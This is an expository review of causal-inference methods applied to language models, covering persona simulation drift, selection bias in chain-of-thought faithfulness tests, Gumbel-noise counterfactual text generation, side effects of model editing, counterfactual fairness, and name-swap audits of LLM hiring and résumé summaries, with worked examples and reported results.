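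This can distort the effect a researcher is trying to measure. In a simulated investment decision, Ren and colleagues told the models that the user had no colour preference and that the colours of the funds' brochures were random. Changing the user from cautious to risk-seeking raised the share choosing the riskier fund by 95 percentage points when that fund had the vivid brochure, but by only 69.5 points when it had the muted one. These figures are averages over five models. Three had a large gap between the two conditions, and two had almost none. Some models with large gaps could still report correctly that the user had no colour preference, so a model's correct answers about its persona don't show that its choices will match that persona.

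Ren and colleagues also intervened inside the models by blocking attention (the mechanism that draws information from earlier parts of the text) from the options and the question to the description of the user's attitude to risk. This reduced the unwanted shifts by 72% to 88%, but also removed nearly all of the description's effect on the decisions it was meant to influence.

Comparing simulated effects with human ones is the most direct check. Gui and Toubia cite a comparison across 70 American studies in which GPT-4's predicted effects correlated strongly with the real ones (0.85) but were systematically too large. Kutzner, Kacperski and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for a company that sells simulated respondents, argue in *Consequential Behaviour and Representational Fairness in the Validation of Synthetic Research* that experiments on copies of one persona need their own validation,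 beyond matching average survey answers. They propose comparing the direction and approximate size of each effect with those from a human experiment with the same population, manipulation and outcome.

### Faithfulness tests that keep only correct answers

Researchers also test whether a model's answer depends on its written reasoning, a property called faithfulness. They may insert a mistake into the reasoning, cut it short or change a value that later steps use, then check whether the answer changes as it should. Some analyses include only the problems that the model originally answered correctly. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (Pan and Pan, 2026) examines how this restriction affects the result.

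Let C be 1 if the original answer is correct, and let A be 1 if the model complies, meaning that its answer changes appropriately after the edit. The gap Δ is the compliance rate among correctly answered problems minus the rate among all problems. It always satisfies

Δ = Cov(A, C) / P(C = 1)

The covariance is positive when compliance and correctness tend to occur together. Difficulty D could produce this pattern, because a model is likely to do worse on both counts when a problem is hard. Let π(d) be the model's accuracy at difficulty d and η(d) its compliance rate. If compliance and correctness are unrelated among problems of equal difficulty, the gap becomes

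Δ = Cov(η(D), π(D)) / P(C = 1)

Suppose easy and hard problems are equally common. The model answers 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones correctly, and its compliance rate is 80% on easy problems and 40% on hard ones. Its true average compliance is 60%. Out of every 100 problems, it answers 60 correctly, and 45 of those are easy. Measured compliance among correct answers is therefore 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70%.

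The formula gives the same gap. The average of η times π is (0.8 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.3) / 2 = 0.42, and the product of their averages is 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. The covariance is the difference between these, 0.06, and dividing it by the accuracy of 0.6 gives 0.10.

Pan and Pan measured the gap on arithmetic problems made of linked operations. They replaced one intermediate value in each problem, presented the edited problem separately and used a program to calculate the new correct answer.

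| Model | Problems | Accuracy | Compliance, all problems | Compliance, correct answers only | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 1,000 | 51.5% | 50.7% | 58.1% | 7.4 (4.3 to 10.4) |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 300 | 48.3% | 52.7% | 58.6% | 6.0 (0.2 to 11.8) |
| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 200 | 66.5% | 55.5% | 57.9% | 2.4 (−2.6 to 7.2) |
| GLM-5.2 | 100 | 79.0% | 44.0% | 45.6% | 1.6 (−3.4 to 6.6) |

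All four gaps are positive, though the intervals for the last two models include zero. Pan and Pan then grouped the problems by the number of operations they could edit, as a stand-in for difficulty. Variation between these groups accounted for 42.8% of the gap for GLM-5.3 and 21.9% for DeepSeek-v4-flash, though the second figure is very uncertain, with an interval from −39% to 112%.

They caution that these shares are descriptive. Measuring how much of the gap difficulty causes would require varying difficulty while holding the other causes of correctness fixed. The share also depends on which measure stands in for difficulty. When they grouped GLM-5.3's problems by how far the edit moved the correct answer, the share was 26.6%. The number of operations is an imperfect measure of difficulty, since GLM-5.3's compliance was 38% on problems with three operations and 55% on those with eleven.

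If compliance and correctness had been unrelated within each group of problems with the same number of operations, differences between the groups would have explained the whole gap. Most of the gap remained within the groups, so the formula with η and π does not fully describe these results when D is the number of operations. This may be partly due to the scoring, which counted a model as compliant if it solved the edited problem correctly. A model that can solve a problem can probably also solve a slightly altered copy.

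### Confounding and selection

A confounder distorts a comparison even when researchers count every case. In the faithfulness test, researchers make the edit themselves and apply it to every problem, so difficulty does not confound the edit's effect. Difficulty matters only because they then discard the wrong answers, which leaves too many easy problems. This is selection, and the gap disappears if they keep all the answers. In the simulation, no users were discarded, so keeping everyone would not help. Lin and colleagues call their bias "selection bias", but they mean that the two conditions contain different kinds of users.

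Selection can also create a correlation, as in the example of the newspaper and the nurses. Suppose a model can reach a correct answer either through its written reasoning or by copying a hint. Correctness is a collider, a common effect of these two variables. Correct answers that did not come from the reasoning must usually have come from the hint, so the two routes become related among correct answers even if they are unrelated across all problems. Pan and Pan show that this could in theory reverse the ranking of two models. In an extreme constructed case, where reasoning without a hint almost never succeeds, a model with a true faithfulness of 45% scores 50%, while one with 70% scores 31%.

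They found no sign of copying in the main experiment, although their detector would miss a model that used a correct hint without mentioning it. In a separate test, they told DeepSeek-v4-pro to rely on a stated value that was wrong. It gave that value as its answer all 12 times. An evaluation that kept only correct answers would have dropped all of these cases.

If the discarded answers are unavailable, researchers can weight each correct answer by one over the model's accuracy at that level of difficulty. In the worked example, each correct answer to an easy problem counts 1/0.9 times and each correct answer to a hard one 1/0.3 times. Easy and hard problems then carry equal weight again, and measured compliance returns to 60%. This method assumes compliance is unrelated to correctness within each level and the model answers at least some problems correctly at every level. For GLM-5.3, reweighting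 by the number of operations removed only 23% to 34% of the gap.

Pan and Pan recommend scoring all answers where possible. This requires no assumption about difficulty, but the researcher has to know how each answer should change, even when the original answer was wrong. A program can calculate this for arithmetic, but most questions in ordinary language have no single correct answer after an edit. Compliance is also hard to interpret when the original answer was wrong. The four models complied in 38% to 51% of those cases, which could reflect partly faithful reasoning or coincidence. If researchers can score only some answers, Pan and Pan ask them to state which ones the result covers.

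## Computing what a model would have written under an intervention

Simulated users drift because the model makes up the unstated parts of a person afresh in each conversation. Randomness causes a similar problem in any text that a model writes. Suppose a user asks a model for its favourite colour, and it answers that it likes blue, the colour of the sea. Chatzi, Corvelo Benz and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Token Generation in Large Language Models*, ask how the answer would have continued if the model had named purple. If the user changes the word and has the model finish the answer again, the two endings may differ partly by chance. The software picks each token at random, so the ending might have changed even if the user had left "blue" in place.

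Running a model again after a change, with fresh randomness, is an intervention, and it shows what the changed model tends to write. A counterfactual is what one existing text would have been with the change but the same randomness. Nobody has the equations behind a doctor's note, but anyone with a model's weights can compute the probability of every token in its text. The only missing equation is the one for the random choice between tokens, so researchers have to supply it.

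### Turning a random choice into an equation

The last layer of a language model gives each token i in the vocabulary a score ℓ_i, called a logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities:

p_i = exp(ℓ_i) / Σ_j exp(ℓ_j)

The software then draws a token with these probabilities. A method called the Gumbel-max trick makes the same draw by adding a separate random number U_i to each logit and taking the token with the largest total:

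token = argmax_i (ℓ_i + U_i)

Each U_i comes from the Gumbel distribution, in which the probability of a value below x is exp(−exp(−x)). Replacing ℓ_i with log p_i doesn't change which token has the largest total, because the two differ by the same amount for every token. The token with the largest log p_i + U_i is also the one with the smallest exp(−U_i)/p_i. Since exp(−U_i) has an exponential distribution, token i has the smallest value with probability exactly p_i.

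Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*, used this trick to build a causal model and ask whether particular patients would have fared better under a different treatment policy. Chatzi and colleagues applied the approach to language models, as did Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues (2024), in *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation from Language Models*. Once the noise is fixed, the prompt and the weights determine the whole text. A researcher can recover the noise (abduction), change a word or the model (action) and generate the text again with the same noise (prediction).

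Suppose a model has three possible next tokens with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and it wrote the second. An edit to the model changes the probabilities to 0.5, 0.45 and 0.05. The table shows one set of noise values that could have produced the second token.

| | First token | Second token | Third token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log probability before the edit | −0.51 | −1.20 | −2.30 |
| Noise | 0.20 | 1.50 | 0.60 |
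| Total before the edit | −0.31 | 0.30 | −1.70 |
| Log probability after the edit | −0.69 | −0.80 | −3.00 |
| Total after the edit | −0.49 | 0.70 | −2.40 |

The edited model writes the second token 45% of the time with fresh noise, but always writes it with the original noise, whatever the exact noise values were. The edit multiplies the three probabilities by 0.83, 1.5 and 0.5, which adds −0.18, 0.41 and −0.69 to the totals. The second token already had the largest total and gained the most, so no other token can overtake it.

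Oberst and Sontag call this property counterfactual stability. If the model wrote token i, a different token j can replace it only if

p′_j / p_j > p′_i / p_i

where p is the probability before the change and p′ the probability after it. In words, j's probability must have grown by a larger factor than i's, or shrunk by less.

The answer is less certain if the model originally wrote one of the other tokens:

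| Token before the edit | First after it | Second after it | Third after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (60% of cases) | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Second (30% of cases) | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Third (10% of cases) | 16% | 34% | 50% |
| All cases | 50% | 45% | 5% |

The last row is the weighted average of the others, and it matches the edited model's own probabilities. Reusing the noise therefore affects only which new token goes with which old one, not how often the edited model writes each token.

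### Saving or inferring the noise

Chatzi and colleagues control the software that generates the text, so they can save the noise. They store the state of the random-number generator at each position and recreate the noise when they need it, which takes much less memory than storing one number for every token in the vocabulary at every position. They need the state at each position because the new continuation begins partway through the text, and restarting from the original seed would give it the noise meant for the beginning.

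Ravfogel and colleagues infer the noise from the text, which also works when nobody saved it, provided that the model really did generate the text by sampling. At each position they do the following:

1. Draw a total for the token that appears in the text from a Gumbel distribution shifted by log Σ_j exp(ℓ_j). This is how the largest total is distributed. With log probabilities in place of logits, the shift is zero.
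2. Draw a total for every other token from a Gumbel distribution shifted by that token's logit, allowing only values below the first total.
3. Subtract the logits from the totals to get the noise.

In the worked example, step 1 might give 0.30 for the second token, and step 2 might give −0.31 and −1.70 for the others. Subtracting each token's log probability from its value gives the noise in the table. Many other sets of noise would fit the same text, so repeating the procedure gives a range of counterfactual texts. Using saved noise gives exactly one. If the new text is longer than the original, the extra positions get fresh noise.

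Both methods assign noise to each position in the text. If a change makes the new version one token longer, each later token gets the noise that the next token had in the original, and this shift alone may make the texts diverge.

### Stories and fictional people

Chatzi and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write a story about a Captain Lyra, who finds a magic island, loses its treasure and ends up alone. They renamed her Maeve in the first sentence and generated the rest again. When they used fresh noise, the story diverged after a few words. When they reused the original noise, the second sentence stayed the same word for word, but the captain later wished for her lost love and got him back. Changing the name had changed the ending, although a reader would probably consider the name irrelevant to the plot.

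They also replaced random tokens in the answers to 2,000 real user questions and regenerated what followed. On both Llama 3 8B and Ministral 8B, the continuations were closer to the originals with saved noise than with fresh noise. Stability makes this likely by design, so the result confirms that the method works as intended but not that its counterfactuals are correct.

The method can also measure how a model treats social groups. Chatzi and colleagues had both models produce fictional census records, which listed each person's age, sex, citizenship, race, ethnicity, marital status, number of children, occupation, income and education, in that order. They kept 114 people from Llama 3 and 158 from Ministral. To estimate the total effect of sex on income, they changed a person's sex and regenerated everything after it with the saved noise. To estimate the direct effect, they changed the sex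 but kept the attributes between sex and income fixed, and regenerated only the income. Education could not mediate the effect of sex on income, because the models wrote it after the income.

With Llama 3, most men's incomes would have stayed the same or fallen if they had been women, and most women's would have stayed the same or risen if they had been men. The total effect varied more between people than the direct effect, and Chatzi and colleagues describe both as moderate. Men and women had the same median income in the original records, so comparing the medians would have missed the effect. With Ministral, Native American and Native Hawaiian people would have had more education, on average, if they had belonged to any other race, and Asian Americans would have had less. If the Asian Americans had been Black, their occupations would have shifted from science and technology towards the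 humanities.

These findings describe texts from two small models, not Americans, and they come from only three runs of one prompt per model. An average effect, such as the one on education, does not depend on the Gumbel noise, because rerunning the model many times with fresh noise would give the same average. The share of men whose income would have fallen does depend on it, because calculating that share requires pairing each man with one particular woman.

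### Side effects of editing a model

Ravfogel and colleagues changed the model instead of the text. They used MEMIT, a technique that alters selected weights to change a fact, to change the Louvre's location to Rome in one copy of GPT2-XL and koalas' location to New Zealand in another. They also steered GPT2-XL and Llama 3 8B by shifting the models' activations as they ran. One form of steering was meant to make answers more truthful, and another to change a person's gender from male to female. They also compared Llama 3 with its instruction-tuned version.

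For each comparison, the original model generated continuations from the first five words of 500 English Wikipedia sentences. Ravfogel and colleagues inferred the noise and used it to regenerate the sentences with the changed model. Almost none of the sentences concerned the Louvre, koalas or gender, so a precise change should have left them unchanged. The researchers measured the difference by edit distance, the share of one text that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to turn it into the other.

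The two MEMIT edits were the most precise, with an edit distance of 10% to 15%. In five randomly chosen examples, each edit left four continuations untouched. The koala edit changed a species' location from Mexico and Central America to Switzerland and Italy. Steering and instruction tuning each changed all five continuations. The truthfulness result is hard to interpret because, judging by its name, the steered model was built on the instruction-tuned Llama 3, so the tuning may account for part of the change.

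Reusing the noise makes this test possible. An unchanged model would reproduce every sentence exactly, so any difference comes from the edit to the model, whereas two runs with fresh noise would differ anyway. But a small change in the model can still produce a large edit distance, because one different token near the start of a sentence alters the probabilities of all the tokens after it and can change the rest of the sentence.

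Ravfogel and colleagues also tested texts about the edited fact, using 75 in which the original model mentioned both the Louvre and Paris. After the edit, 54.6% of the counterfactual texts placed the museum in Rome and 45.4% still mentioned Paris. This probably understates how well the edit worked, because three of the 13 prompts already contained the word "Paris", and reusing the noise from texts that mention Paris makes the word more likely to reappear.

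The counterfactual texts changed in other ways too. In one, the founder of the Louvre changed from Bernard le Gendre to Pope Hadrian. Ravfogel and colleagues count such changes as side effects of the edit or as signs of spurious associations in the model. A change of founder could also be a sensible consequence of the move, since a museum in Rome would have a different history, and edit distance cannot distinguish such consequences from side effects or spurious associations.

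### Other equations, other counterfactuals

Gumbel noise is one way to draw a token with given probabilities. Another is to lay the probabilities end to end between 0 and 1, draw a single random number and take the token whose interval contains it. Oberst and Sontag point out that the order of the intervals does not affect the probabilities but can change the counterfactual. For the worked example, the table shows what the edited model would have written if the original token had been the first.

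| How the software draws the token | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gumbel noise | 81% | 19% | 0% |
| Intervals in the order first, second, third | 83% | 17% | 0% |
| Intervals in the order first, third, second | 83% | 8% | 8% |
| A new, independent draw | 50% | 45% | 5% |

All four methods agree on the probabilities before the edit and on those after it, so no amount of generated text could show which method is right. The last two rows violate stability, because the third token sometimes replaces the first even though the third token's probability fell by more.

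The same problem arose with the earlier question of whether the patient at North would have received her diagnosis at South. The answer depended on an assumption that no experiment could test. De Lara (2025), in *Canonical Representations of Markovian Structural Causal Models*, concludes that analysts can only choose such an assumption, and proposes models that keep the choice separate from the testable facts.

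Stability rules out some mechanisms but leaves many. Ravfogel and colleagues therefore appeal to a 1927 theory of decision-making by the psychologist Louis Thurstone. It assumes that each option has a fixed value, that independent noise from a single distribution is added to each value, and that the option with the highest total is chosen. With more than two options, only Gumbel noise then reproduces the softmax probabilities. The proof is sound, but Thurstone described how people choose, and a program that samples tokens need not work that way. Ravfogel and colleagues acknowledge that they rely on precedent and that other stable mechanisms exist.

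People can inspect the mechanism a program uses to generate text. If the software used Gumbel noise and saved it, as in the experiments by Chatzi and colleagues, the counterfactual text is what that program would have produced under the intervention. The choice of mechanism is harder to justify for text from a model that used a different sampler.

### Rerunning as the counterfactual

Beckers (2025), in *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models*, argues that for a changed prompt, rerunning the model is already the right way to compute a counterfactual. Computers imitate randomness with deterministic programs, which may be seeded from the clock, so taken literally, what a model would have written can depend on when the user asked. Beckers considers such details irrelevant because people use "language model" to mean a system whose draws are truly random, with no hidden noise to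 recover.

On this view, the original text is evidence only about what happens under the original prompt. Every generated token depends on the whole prompt, so nothing from the original draw carries over when the prompt changes. The counterfactual probability of a text y under a new prompt x* is P(y | x*). Anyone who can query a model can estimate this probability, including users of commercial models that do not expose their samplers.

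Beckers treats stability as an optional bias towards the original text. It helps when a user wants to change a few words and keep the rest, but hinders counterfactual explanations, which require finding a small change in the prompt that leads to a very different answer. Gumbel noise also has effects beyond stability. In one of Beckers's examples, three outcomes have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3, and the second occurs. The probabilities then change to 0.4, 0 and 0.6. The second outcome is now impossible, and having observed it gives no obvious reason to prefer either of the others, but the Gumbel model assigns them probabilities of 0.35 and 0.65.

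For users who want stability, Beckers proposes deleting the tokens that stability rules out and rescaling the probabilities of the rest. In the worked example, when the first token is observed, this gives the first token a probability of 53% and the second 47%. The method is simple, but its results no longer average to the edited model's probabilities. Over all the original tokens, the first would appear in 37% of counterfactuals, although the edited model writes it 50% of the time.

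The argument for rerunning applies to changed prompts, and Beckers leaves changes to a model's weights for later work. Rerunning is enough to estimate an average, such as the effect of race on education in the census records, and it requires fewer assumptions. Rerunning cannot show whether an edit changed a particular sentence, because rerunning the unedited model would probably change the sentence too.

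### Tokens and meanings

Reusing the noise makes the original token more likely to appear again, even where it means something else. *Abstract Counterfactuals for Language Model Agents* (Pona, Kazemi and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a text adventure in which a model picks numbered options. The model meets a bear in the woods and picks option 2, which is to hide. In the counterfactual, it meets a lion in the jungle, and option 2 is to face the animal. Reusing the token-level noise makes "2" more likely again, so the model is more likely to choose the reckless option even though its original choice was cautious.

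Their method, abstract counterfactuals, adds a variable Y for the meaning of an action, in this case whether it is cautious. It has three steps:

1. Work out Y for the original action and infer the noise behind Y, leaving the noise behind the tokens alone.
2. Use this noise to calculate how likely each value of Y is in the new situation.
3. Divide each value's probability among the actions that have this meaning, in proportion to how likely the model is to choose them.

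Suppose that in the jungle the model would pick options 1, 2 and 3 with probabilities of 30%, 50% and 20%, and that options 1 and 3 are cautious. If step 2 raises the probability of a cautious choice from 50% to 80%, the probabilities of the three options become 48%, 20% and 32%.

The categories can come from an expert or a second language model. The method needs only samples from the model under study, so it works without access to the weights. Pona and colleagues also prove that their counterfactuals, like those from Gumbel noise, average out to the model's ordinary behaviour in the new situation.

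As they define it, however, the method carries information from one situation to the other only through randomness in how actions map to categories. If the action and the situation completely determine the category, there is no noise to infer in step 1, and the formula gives the same result as rerunning the model. Pona and colleagues also warn that using too few categories loses important detail and using too many makes the results hard to interpret.

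Abstract counterfactuals kept the meaning of the original action more consistently than the token-level method in all three tests, which used a text-based game about social decisions, short biographies and Reddit comments. In one biography, the token-level method did not preserve the person's profession after steering for gender. Measuring consistency of meaning favours a method designed to carry it over. As with the choice of noise, no observation could show which counterfactual is correct.

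## Counterfactual fairness and tests that swap names

When Chatzi and colleagues changed a fictional person's sex, they either let the person's other attributes change too or kept them fixed. Anyone who tests a model for discrimination faces the same choice. They can change only an applicant's sex or race, or also change everything that sex or race would have affected.

### The definition

Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, consider a prediction fair to a person if it would have been the same had that person belonged to another demographic group. Let A be the protected attribute, X the person's other recorded attributes, U the unobserved background variables and Ŷ the prediction. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with X = x and A = a,

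P(Ŷ_{A←a}(U) = y | X = x, A = a) = P(Ŷ_{A←a′}(U) = y | X = x, A = a)

for every possible prediction y and every other group a′. The subscript A←a′ means that the analyst sets A to a′ and recomputes everything that depends on it. Both sides condition on the facts about the actual person, so the calculation follows the usual steps of abduction, action and prediction. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (2018) describes U as standing for one particular person at one point in time.

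Kusner and colleagues hold constant only what does not depend on the protected attribute A. Some paraphrases omit this condition and, taken literally, describe a different counterfactual. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) describes a world in which only the protected attribute has changed, "everything else remaining equal". American courts have used similar words. In Carson v. Bethlehem Steel, cited in a Phenomenal World essay (2019), the test was whether the employer would have acted the same way had the employee been of a different race "and everything else had been the same".

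### One résumé, opposite verdicts

Suppose Anna applies for a job with six years of experience. In the analyst's causal model, every woman loses two years of paid work to caring for relatives (the number is invented):

experience := U − 2 for women, and U for men

Anna's U is therefore 8, and she would have had eight years of experience as a man. The employer is considering two rules: invite everyone with at least seven years of experience, or add two years to women's experience before applying the same cutoff.

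| Rule | Anna, 6 years | Same résumé with a man's name, 6 years | Anna had she been a man, 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven years for everyone | Rejected | Rejected | Invited |
| Seven years, with two added for women | Invited | Rejected | Invited |

A rule that requires seven years of experience from everyone passes a test that changes only the name, but it is not counterfactually fair. A rule that first adds two years to women's experience fails the name test but is counterfactually fair, because its decision depends only on U. Kusner and colleagues prove that any predictor is counterfactually fair if it uses only variables that the protected attribute does not affect. They also note that two people with the same X and different A usually differ in U. For example, a man with six years of experience is not Anna's counterfactual, because his U is 6 and hers is different.

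Removing the protected attribute from the data can make a predictor less fair. Kusner and colleagues imagine an insurer that predicts accidents from whether a car is red. Aggressive drivers prefer red cars and have more accidents. Members of one race also prefer red cars but drive no more aggressively than anyone else. An insurer whose model uses only colour will overcharge members of that race. In a linear version, a model that uses both race and colour can infer each driver's aggressiveness, and its predictions are counterfactually fair.

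The choice between the two counterfactuals is partly moral. A name swap detects unequal treatment of identical applications, while the propagated version also counts disadvantages that the applicant already had. An employer might reply that the job requires experience. Path-specific effects, which the PopResume study applies to résumés, allow for this reply by treating some causal paths as acceptable. *The Use and Misuse of Counterfactuals in Ethical Machine Learning* (2021) points out that counterfactual fairness cannot be applied until someone decides which counterfactual worlds to consider.

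The propagated version also depends on equations that even experiments cannot fully check, as in the example of the patient at North. If caring for relatives had not taken any years from Anna, adding two would simply favour her. Kusner and colleagues used the method to predict the first-year grades of 21,790 American law students from entrance exam scores and earlier grades. They assumed that race and sex affected all these scores, so they based the fair predictions on either a hidden variable for the student's knowledge or the part of each score that race and sex did not explain. The typical error was 0.873 with all the data, 0.894 without race and sex, and 0.918 or 0.929 for the two fair versions. The fair versions were therefore somewhat less accurate, and these errors do not confirm that the predictions were fair, because that depends on the assumed causal model.

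For a language model, the propagated version would require the résumé that Anna would have had as a man, with different jobs and perhaps a different degree. Most audits change only the name. Yashwant, Dubey and colleagues, most of whom work for the staffing company ManpowerGroup, write in *Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking Systems* (2026) that paired résumés implement the definition of Kusner and colleagues almost directly. This is true only if the applicant would have had the same qualifications as a member of the other group.

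### A labour-market experiment with a model as the employer

Name swaps come from correspondence studies, in which economists send fictitious applications to real employers. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) found that applicants with distinctively White names received 50% more callbacks than those with distinctively Black names, a gap of about 3.2 percentage points. Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent about 83,000 applications to 108 of the largest American companies and found a gap of 1.6 points within employers. An auditor testing a language model can submit the same application under both names.

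In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) applied the design of Kline, Rose and Walters to 14 models. They took 6,007 real advertisements for entry-level jobs and made four pairs of applicants for each, which left 24,024 complete pairs. The applicants in each pair had the same age, sex, education and work history, and differed only in name. They prompted each model to act as a hiring manager and answer "yes" or "no" to offering the applicant a phone interview. They set the temperature to zero, so each model always output its most probable token.

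The table gives the results for five of the models in percentage points. Positive numbers favour White or male names.

| Model | White minus Black | Male minus female |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | −0.37 | −0.03 (not significant) |
| Gemma-4-31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 (not significant) | +0.11 (not significant) |

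GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, was the only one that significantly favoured White names or men. Of the 13 newer models, seven clearly favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points for Llama-3.1-8B. Two more slightly favoured Black names, but their gaps were no longer significant after correcting for testing many models. The other four had no significant gap. Claude 3 Haiku had the largest gender gap, 5.80 points in favour of women.

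Gao and colleagues suggest that training on human preferences first reversed the bias that models had learned from text and later moved them towards neutrality. The evidence for this sequence is thin, because only one model is from 2023 and the move towards neutrality is clearest in OpenAI's models. Anthropic's models moved away from neutrality on race, from no significant gap in Claude 3 Haiku to a gap of 0.70 points in favour of Black names in Claude Haiku 4.5. Meta's Llama-3.3-70B had no significant racial gap, but it is also much larger than Llama-3.1-8B.

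A small average gap can hide many changed decisions. Llama-3.1-8B gave the two applicants different answers in 3,643 pairs, or 15% of the total. It favoured the Black name in about 9% of pairs and the White name in 6%, which left an average gap of three points. Kusner and colleagues rejected average effects as a standard of fairness because a system could discriminate strongly against half of all people and in favour of the other half without changing the average. However, some of these decisions might have changed with any new name, and the audit did not test for this by including pairs with two White names or two Black names.

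### Names and the tails of résumé summaries

A recruiter may see only a model's summary of each applicant, not its decision. In *Bias in the Tails*, Nghiem, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026) tested whether names affect such summaries. They built 1,073 artificial résumés from an official American database of occupations and matched each with up to three real job advertisements. Each résumé appeared under eight names, which varied by gender and by race or ethnicity (White, Black, Hispanic or Asian). Four models, GPT-4o-mini, Qwen2.5-32B, Llama-3.1-8B and a 9-billion-parameter Gemma, wrote 982,656 summaries in total. The researchers prompted the models to write three factual sentences and one evaluating the applicant's fit for the job, and to refer to the applicant as "they".

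On average, the names made almost no difference. Mean length differed between groups by less than one token, and mean sentiment by no more than 0.01 on a scale from −1 to 1. The factual sentences also stayed close to the résumé. In rare cases, however, two versions of the evaluative sentence differed greatly. For one applicant for a chief executive's job, Llama wrote of the "ability to direct staff" under an Asian woman's name and of "staff management" under a Black man's. A classifier scored the first sentence 0.08 and the second 0.90 for how strongly they presented the applicant as acting on their own initiative.

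A model's wording can vary between runs of the same prompt, so Nghiem and colleagues also ran each prompt twice under the same name. They called a difference large if it exceeded 95% of the differences between these repeated runs. For the three open models, changing the name produced large differences more often than rerunning the prompt did, but for GPT-4o-mini it produced them hardly more often. Swapping names associated with the same race usually produced fewer large differences than swapping names associated with different races, and the length of the names did not matter. This suggests that the models responded to the names' racial associations.

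Nghiem and colleagues then had GPT-4o-mini and Gemma score the applicants' fit from 1 to 10. The judges saw the résumé, the whole summary, or only its evaluative sentence. The table covers summaries written by Gemma. A decision changes if the score is at least 6 with one name and below 6 with the other.

| Judge | What it read | Scores differed by 2 or more among the eight names | Decision changed between two names |
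|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Résumé | 5.4% | 5.6% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Evaluative sentence | 14.0% | 8.8% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Whole summary | 5.9% | 4.4% |
| Gemma | Résumé | 8.1% | 2.9% |
| Gemma | Evaluative sentence | 20.6% | 10.2% |
| Gemma | Whole summary | 8.3% | 4.4% |

When the judges read the résumé, they consistently scored some groups higher than others. When they read only the evaluative sentence, their scores varied more, but no group had a meaningful advantage. Nghiem and colleagues call this symmetric instability, and an audit that compared group averages would miss it. Scores based on the whole summary were about as stable overall as those based on the résumé, but they were less stable for the applicants whose evaluative sentences varied most.

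Much of this instability would probably have occurred without any change of name. Between 72% and 88% of the cases with a large difference between names also had a large difference between two runs under the same name. The table has no comparison scores for eight summaries written under a single name, so it overstates the effect of names by an unknown amount. Nghiem and colleagues conclude from the overlap that an employer can find most of the fragile cases by running the model twice, without knowing anyone's race.

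The two audits reach different conclusions about direction. The task is a likelier reason than the choice of models, since both audits included GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-8B. In the hiring audit, the model saw the name when it made its decision. In the summary study, one model saw the name and another judged a text that almost never contained it, so a preference for a group could reach the judge only through the wording. When the judges in that study read the résumé with the name on it, consistent differences between groups also appeared.

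Yashwant and colleagues found that the choice of measure also matters. They ranked 100 artificial candidates for five jobs and added signals of sex, age, residence, language or disability. Scores and shortlists stayed within their limits, but the results for rank changes and ranking quality were borderline. One borderline result came from résumés with no demographic signal, so it cannot be evidence of bias.

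### Conditions for a valid edit

A swap measures the effect of a social cue only if the edit changes nothing else that matters. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Causal Effect of Social Bias on Faithfulness Hallucinations*, set three conditions for such edits:

- Effectiveness: the edit reliably produces the intended cue.
- Precision: the edit leaves the topic, tone and other details of the text unchanged.
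- Consistency: every version of the text receives the same amount of editing.

They used such edits to test whether stereotypes make models contradict the text in front of them, an error known as a faithfulness hallucination. In one story, two neighbours receive bad news, and the one with post-traumatic stress disorder has to keep the other calm. The model must say who reacted violently, and choosing the neighbour with the disorder would follow the stereotype and contradict the story. Other versions of each story agree with the stereotype, or give both people the same attribute so that no stereotype applies. The dataset has about 11,000 entries on age, disability, gender, religion and social class.

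For each pair of versions, Zhang and colleagues counted the stories where the model erred only in one version (b) and those where it erred only in the other (c). If the edit has no effect, b and c should be about equal. McNemar's test measures the imbalance:

χ² = (b − c)² / (b + c)

The tests covered seven models, five kinds of bias and three pairs of versions, which gave 105 comparisons, and 85 of these showed a significant effect. Stories that contradicted a stereotype caused more errors than neutral ones in 34 of 35 comparisons, and more than stories that agreed with it in 32 of 35. Stories that agreed with a stereotype caused fewer errors than neutral ones in only about half of the comparisons. The neutral stories are a less exact control, because they give both people the same attribute, which may also make the two people harder to tell apart.

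In the extra errors, the models chose the person with the contrasting attribute. How often they chose a bystander did not change significantly. This supports the explanation that the models were following stereotypes rather than just being confused by an unusual story. But χ² grows with the number of stories as well as the size of the effect, so a high value does not mean that stereotypes caused many errors. GPT-4o-mini, for example, had some of the highest values but made errors in fewer than 6% of stories.

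### What a name signals

Precision is the hardest condition for a name swap to meet, because a first name can suggest a person's class and age as well as race. *An Empirical Justification for the Use of Racially Distinctive Names* (2017) states that these experiments assume people respond to the race a name suggests and not to some other factor. Gao and colleagues reduced the problem by giving both applicants the same stated age, education and work history, but the names could still suggest a difference in their parents' class. Using many names per group averages out the peculiarities of each name, but not a class difference shared by most names in a group.

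A test that swaps names can mislead even if the names signal race perfectly. Neumark, in *Detecting Discrimination in Audit and Correspondence Studies*, discusses a result by Heckman and Siegelman that shows why. Suppose an employer believes that two groups are equally able on average but that ability varies more in one of them. If the résumés are weak for the job, the employer will prefer the group that varies more, because it is more likely to contain an exceptional person. If the résumés are strong, the preference reverses. The measured gap therefore depends on the quality of the résumés the researcher wrote. Neumark's correction requires applications that vary in quality. A language model may have learned similar expectations from its training text, so an audit with uniformly strong or weak applicants could get the direction of discrimination wrong.

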